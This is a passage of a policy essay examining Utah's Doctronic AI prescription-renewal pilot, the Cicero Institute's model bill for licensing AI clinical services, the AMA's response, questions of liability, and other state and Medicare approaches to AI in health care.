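News reports have given different numbers for stage one. MedBound Times describes it as 250 prescriptions per drug class, which would mean at least 2,250 prescriptions, since the approved list has at least nine classes. The signed text gives a number of patients and doesn't mention classes.

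The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often its system and the doctors agree, but sets no pass mark. The rate of agreement also tends to overstate the system's accuracy if the doctors see its decision before making their own. Even if the system made no errors across all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the rule of three would exclude only error rates above about 0.24 per cent.

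The state made the pilot legal by promising not to enforce certain laws. Its Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to treat the system's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient. Each new prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician, according to Drug Topics (2026). Professionals who sign off on something are normally answerable for it, even if their review was hasty. In stage three, however, most prescriptions would carry the name of a doctor who hadn't read them and whom the state had promised not to discipline for that.

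### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. Eight doctors and three physician assistants signed the letter. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may now interact with another one. Patients who keep renewing without being reassessed could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

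They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The state could have told them during the more than two months between signing the agreement and announcing the launch. The agreement even required performance test results to go to the state medical board, so its drafters had expected the board to take an interest.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They said medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state had adopted many of the changes they suggested. They noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, and objected that the members should have settled their position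 in a public meeting. They reminded the board that it only advises the department, and offered to share the pilot's data and consult the board on future proposals.

The state's main answer works for stage one, since patients get roughly what the board wants if a doctor properly reviews every renewal. But it doesn't address the board's objection to the later stages, when a patient could receive the drug before a doctor has looked at the case.

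The board's position has a weakness too, since human clinicians don't always reassess patients at each refill. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) describes clinics where a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of a drug that isn't a controlled substance without the prescriber's permission. A fair test would compare Doctronic with these practices as well as with a careful family doctor.

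But the office acknowledged that the comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. Doctronic's software has neither advantage, and it deals with long-term illness, where past test results are especially useful. The woman on apixaban might not know that her kidneys have got worse, so asking her questions might not reveal it.

The memorandum considered three options for dealing with missing records. The state could require Doctronic to get a patient's health record or arrange a free video visit before renewing a prescription, encourage patients to accept one of these and record the reason if they refused, or leave the pilot unchanged. The office recommended encouragement, since by one estimate 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut out the people the service could help most.

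It was stricter about particular drugs, partly because members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The system would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each refill of apixaban. The first supply would last only 30 days. The patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 to have their kidney function checked, and a doctor would review the case twice a year after that. These rules would give the woman in the example a much better chance.

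The memorandum describes the original list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but then calls for blood tests for people taking apixaban and chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug. The list also included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests.

The board lost the argument about suspension, but its members' expertise still shaped the proposed rules. Its role was quite different from that of the Yang–Mills committee in mathematics. Nobody asked the board to review individual renewals, which Doctronic's doctors reviewed.

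### Still in the first stage

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that on 4 November, ten months after the launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension, so the state has presumably extended it.

It is unclear why stage one has lasted so long. Perhaps fewer than 250 patients have used the service, or officials are counting by drug class, or they have held the pilot back because of the criticism. News reports have made the pilot sound bolder than it is. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described it as letting a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

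Medical Economics (2026) reported in May that initial results suggested the pilot was working. Because doctors were still checking the software's decisions, those results can show whether doctors tend to agree with it, but not what happens to patients when no doctor checks. A longer first stage protects current patients, but it delays the answer Utah set up the pilot to get. It also does little for the shortage of doctors, although a doctor may need less time to approve a renewal than to prepare one.

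In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's board of experts to press for strong safeguards, and the consumer group Public Citizen wrote to the state in support of a suspension. Premise 4 is right that AI results put pressure on credentialing bodies, but in Utah the board could only advise. The division holds the power to license, and it had signed the agreement with Doctronic.

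### A licence for the company

Utah waived its licensing rules for one company. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, wants states to create a new kind of licence instead. It published version 2.0 of its model bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in August and version 2.1 on 25 September. The details below come from the August version. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by Nonalgorithmic on the September version, describes the same main provisions.

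The bill would license a company as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". At the highest level, the company's software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case, though it could not prescribe controlled substances. Patients would first have to acknowledge that they were dealing with an AI system without routine human oversight.

The state would have 30 days to say whether an application was complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the research plan needed a full ethics review. If officials missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence once it swore that it met the minimum requirements. That licence would last 90 days or until officials made a decision, whichever came first.

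New licences would normally be provisional for two years. During that time officials could limit the number of patients, restrict the service to certain areas or require doctors to confirm some of its decisions. To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. A company with strong results could apply early.

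That standard can mean two things. In a malpractice case, a court asks whether a doctor acted reasonably towards one patient. A regulator testing software is more likely to compare error rates across thousands of patients. Suppose doctors make a serious mistake in 20 of every 10,000 renewals and the software in 10, but five of the software's mistakes are ones that no competent doctor would make. The bill uses the standard in both ways, so the software could be licensed because of its lower error rate and its owner could still be liable to those five patients. This is sensible, because a low average error rate does not excuse plainly bad care of a particular patient.

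A company with a provisional licence could ignore the caps on area and patient numbers for any patient who had a doctor's referral and met one of several conditions, such as living in an area with a federally recognised shortage of health professionals. Doctronic claimed in its application to Utah that all but five of the state's counties had too few primary care doctors in at least some places. In such a state, the exception could cover much of the population.

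The bill would also give the director of the state's licensing division, rather than medical boards, exclusive power over the companies. A new board of nine people, whom the governor could dismiss at any time, would advise the director. Four would be licensed clinicians, one would represent the public, and four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety. Any rule that materially restricted what licensed companies could do would need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the clinicians and the public member could not pass one without support from at least one of the experts. No other licensing board could stop its members from using or relying on a licensed service. A summary on the Cicero Institute's website says that provisional licences allow "the Medical Board to verify safety data", but the August bill gives that job to the director.

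The institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. Andrew Abbott's account of professions makes this a reasonable worry. But the rule would also block restrictions unrelated to competition, and AI companies have financial interests too. The bill's requirement to publish the safety evidence for each restriction would address protectionism more directly.

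Federal law is another difficulty. The bill treats AI care as the practice of medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a device, which the FDA regulates. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator behind Utah's waiver law, made a similar point with the phrase "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. The bill compares some AI services to tests that a laboratory develops for its own use, and a federal court in Texas ruled in March 2025 that the FDA couldn't regulate such tests as devices. But Congress addressed software specifically in the Cures Act and exempted only some of it, which implies that the FDA may regulate other medical software. Under its own terms, the bill can't authorise anything federal law expressly forbids, so a company with a state licence might still need the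 FDA's permission.

A member of ALEC, a conservative group that circulates model laws among state legislators, has submitted a model bill, ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026. Neither passed, but the ALEC submission means the bill may well return. Iowa's version, *House Study Bill 766*, would have set up a "board of autonomous medical practice". Nurses and doctors quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents health workers, objected that the model bill would let AI systems take over their work and weaken protection for patients.

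### What the doctors propose instead

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". A resolution submitted to the AMA in March had called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA can't make law, but it influences legislators and the doctors who sit on medical boards.

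The policy rules out less than the headline suggests. Under a framework that the AMA published on 13 October, AI systems may take on clinical functions if evidence supports giving them that authority and they keep performing well. The framework uses the word "licensure", which, as Nonalgorithmic points out, a footnote defines as permission for a system to work in a particular clinical role, "not licensure to practice medicine". A regulator might therefore authorise software to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets without recognising its owner as a new kind of provider.

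Academic proposals fall between the AMA's position and the Cicero Institute's. In 2024 David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel suggested in *NEJM AI* that regulators treat clinical generative AI more like a clinician than a device. A system would go through training, examinations and supervised practice before working more independently, and the checks would continue afterwards. The licensing plan from Bressman and colleagues leaves continuing oversight and discipline to state medical boards, which doctors largely run, while the model bill takes that power away from the boards.

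Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts a period of close supervision followed by more freedom if the results are good, but they disagree about who decides whether the results are good enough. A medical board full of possible competitors and a director with a 90-day deadline could judge the same figures differently, which is a strong reason to agree on the pass mark before the trial starts.

### Who answers for harm

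Suppose the woman on apixaban has a stroke caused by bleeding after an AI system renews her prescription with no doctor involved.

The Cicero Institute's best argument for its proposed licence is that it would give patients someone to sue. People already take medical advice from chatbots whose makers disclaim all responsibility. Under the bill, the company would owe a patient a professional duty once the patient reasonably relied on its service. It would have to carry malpractice insurance, post a bond of at least $50,000, and keep a record of each version of its software for two years, as far as it had access to the components, so that investigators could replay a decision.

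Critics reply that the bill also limits what she could recover. During the provisional stage, it caps damages for pain, disability and other non-financial harm unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. She could claim all her medical costs, but if she is retired she has no lost wages, so much of her loss would fall under the cap. Many states also cap such damages in cases against human doctors. The insurance may be a bigger problem. The bill gives the example of cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one faulty update harmed 100 people, $3 million would come to $30,000 each. Officials could demand more cover, because the bill directs them to consider how many patients a company sees.

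The AMA's supporters argue instead that a medical licence binds a person. A board can question a doctor, require retraining or end the doctor's career, and a patient can ask the doctor to explain. Under the bill, the company would have to appoint a doctor as medical director, but that doctor wouldn't automatically be liable for what the software did. Nonalgorithmic criticises this arrangement because the software would make the decision while the only doctor involved was shielded from liability.

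This objection is strong if a doctor made a choice about the woman's treatment, but weaker if the doctor approved her renewal along with hundreds of others that day. Punishing that doctor might satisfy the family without making the next patient safer, whereas the company can correct the fault for everyone at once. The AMA seems to accept part of this. Its liability brief of 29 October would hold developers responsible for what they design, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they could meaningfully exercise. That division is fair, but a patient may end up suing three parties who blame one another, while the Cicero Institute's bill gives her a more obvious defendant.

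Utah's agreement with Doctronic preserved patients' legal remedies, but the company stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a refill, the cap would exceed $200 only for a patient who bought more than 50 refills in six months. In May, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. So patients need a rule that stops a company from using its terms to avoid responsibility, whether or not the state calls its permission a licence.

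### States going in different directions

Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, according to the consultancy Manatt Health, cited by Tanner. By the end of July, governors had signed 33 into law in 22 states. Colorado Legislative Council Staff counted 168 such bills in all of 2025. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a health AI bill, but activity has clearly increased.

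State laws differ on how AI may be used in health care. Seven states have banned AI therapy chatbots. Illinois, which passed its ban in August 2025, lets therapists use AI for administrative work but not to make therapeutic decisions. Texas allows AI in diagnosis and treatment if a practitioner reviews the output. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed person is providing the care. Utah instead suspended its rules for a company.

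AB 1979, a California bill sponsored by the California Nurses Association, would require clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to let professionals exercise independent judgement when software advises them (July version, as described in California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). Putting this duty on employers makes sense because a nurse who has the legal right to overrule an AI system may not use it if the employer counts every disagreement as a delay.

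Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that companies might decide smaller states were "not worth it" if each had its own rules. He also asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Different state rules could help answer this if states published comparable results. But if one state counts patients, another counts prescriptions and a third keeps its data private, patients bear the risk of trying 50 sets of rules and regulators learn little from the results.

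The powers of credentialing bodies vary widely, depending on what each legislature has decided. A medical board might enforce a review rule in Texas, give advice in Utah and have no authority over a licensed AI company under the Cicero Institute's bill. Premise 4 doesn't account for these differences, because it assigns all credentialing bodies the same likely job.

### Who reviews a refusal

An AI system can also harm patients by helping an insurer refuse to cover treatment. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without asking doctors to get permission first. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover certain treatments that officials consider prone to waste, such as some skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery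 for arthritic knees.

Under Medicare's rules, software may help approve a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse one. After a refusal, the treating doctor can send more evidence and try again, or ask to speak to a clinician at the company. The rules therefore require expert review of the decisions most likely to deprive a patient of care and let the rest go through quickly.

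Critics worry about the clinician's incentives because Medicare pays the companies a share of the money they save, so a company earns more when it refuses more requests. Officials say they will adjust payments for the quality of the decisions and audit the companies, which should help if the audits include enough refusals.

Human review may add little, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple program had flagged the claims because the tests didn't match the diagnoses. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine care. Requiring a doctor to make every refusal would have done little to slow such a process, because a doctor had already signed each one.

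Utah's pilot also lets software handle approvals and sends doubtful cases to a person, but its wrong approvals are more dangerous to patients. If Medicare's software wrongly approves knee surgery, the treating surgeon still has to think the operation worthwhile, and much of the loss is money. A patient whose apixaban is wrongly approved in Utah may bleed. In the pilot's third stage, doctors would see every case the system flagged as uncertain but would not review 90 to 95 per cent of its renewals, including most of those it had wrongly classed as safe.
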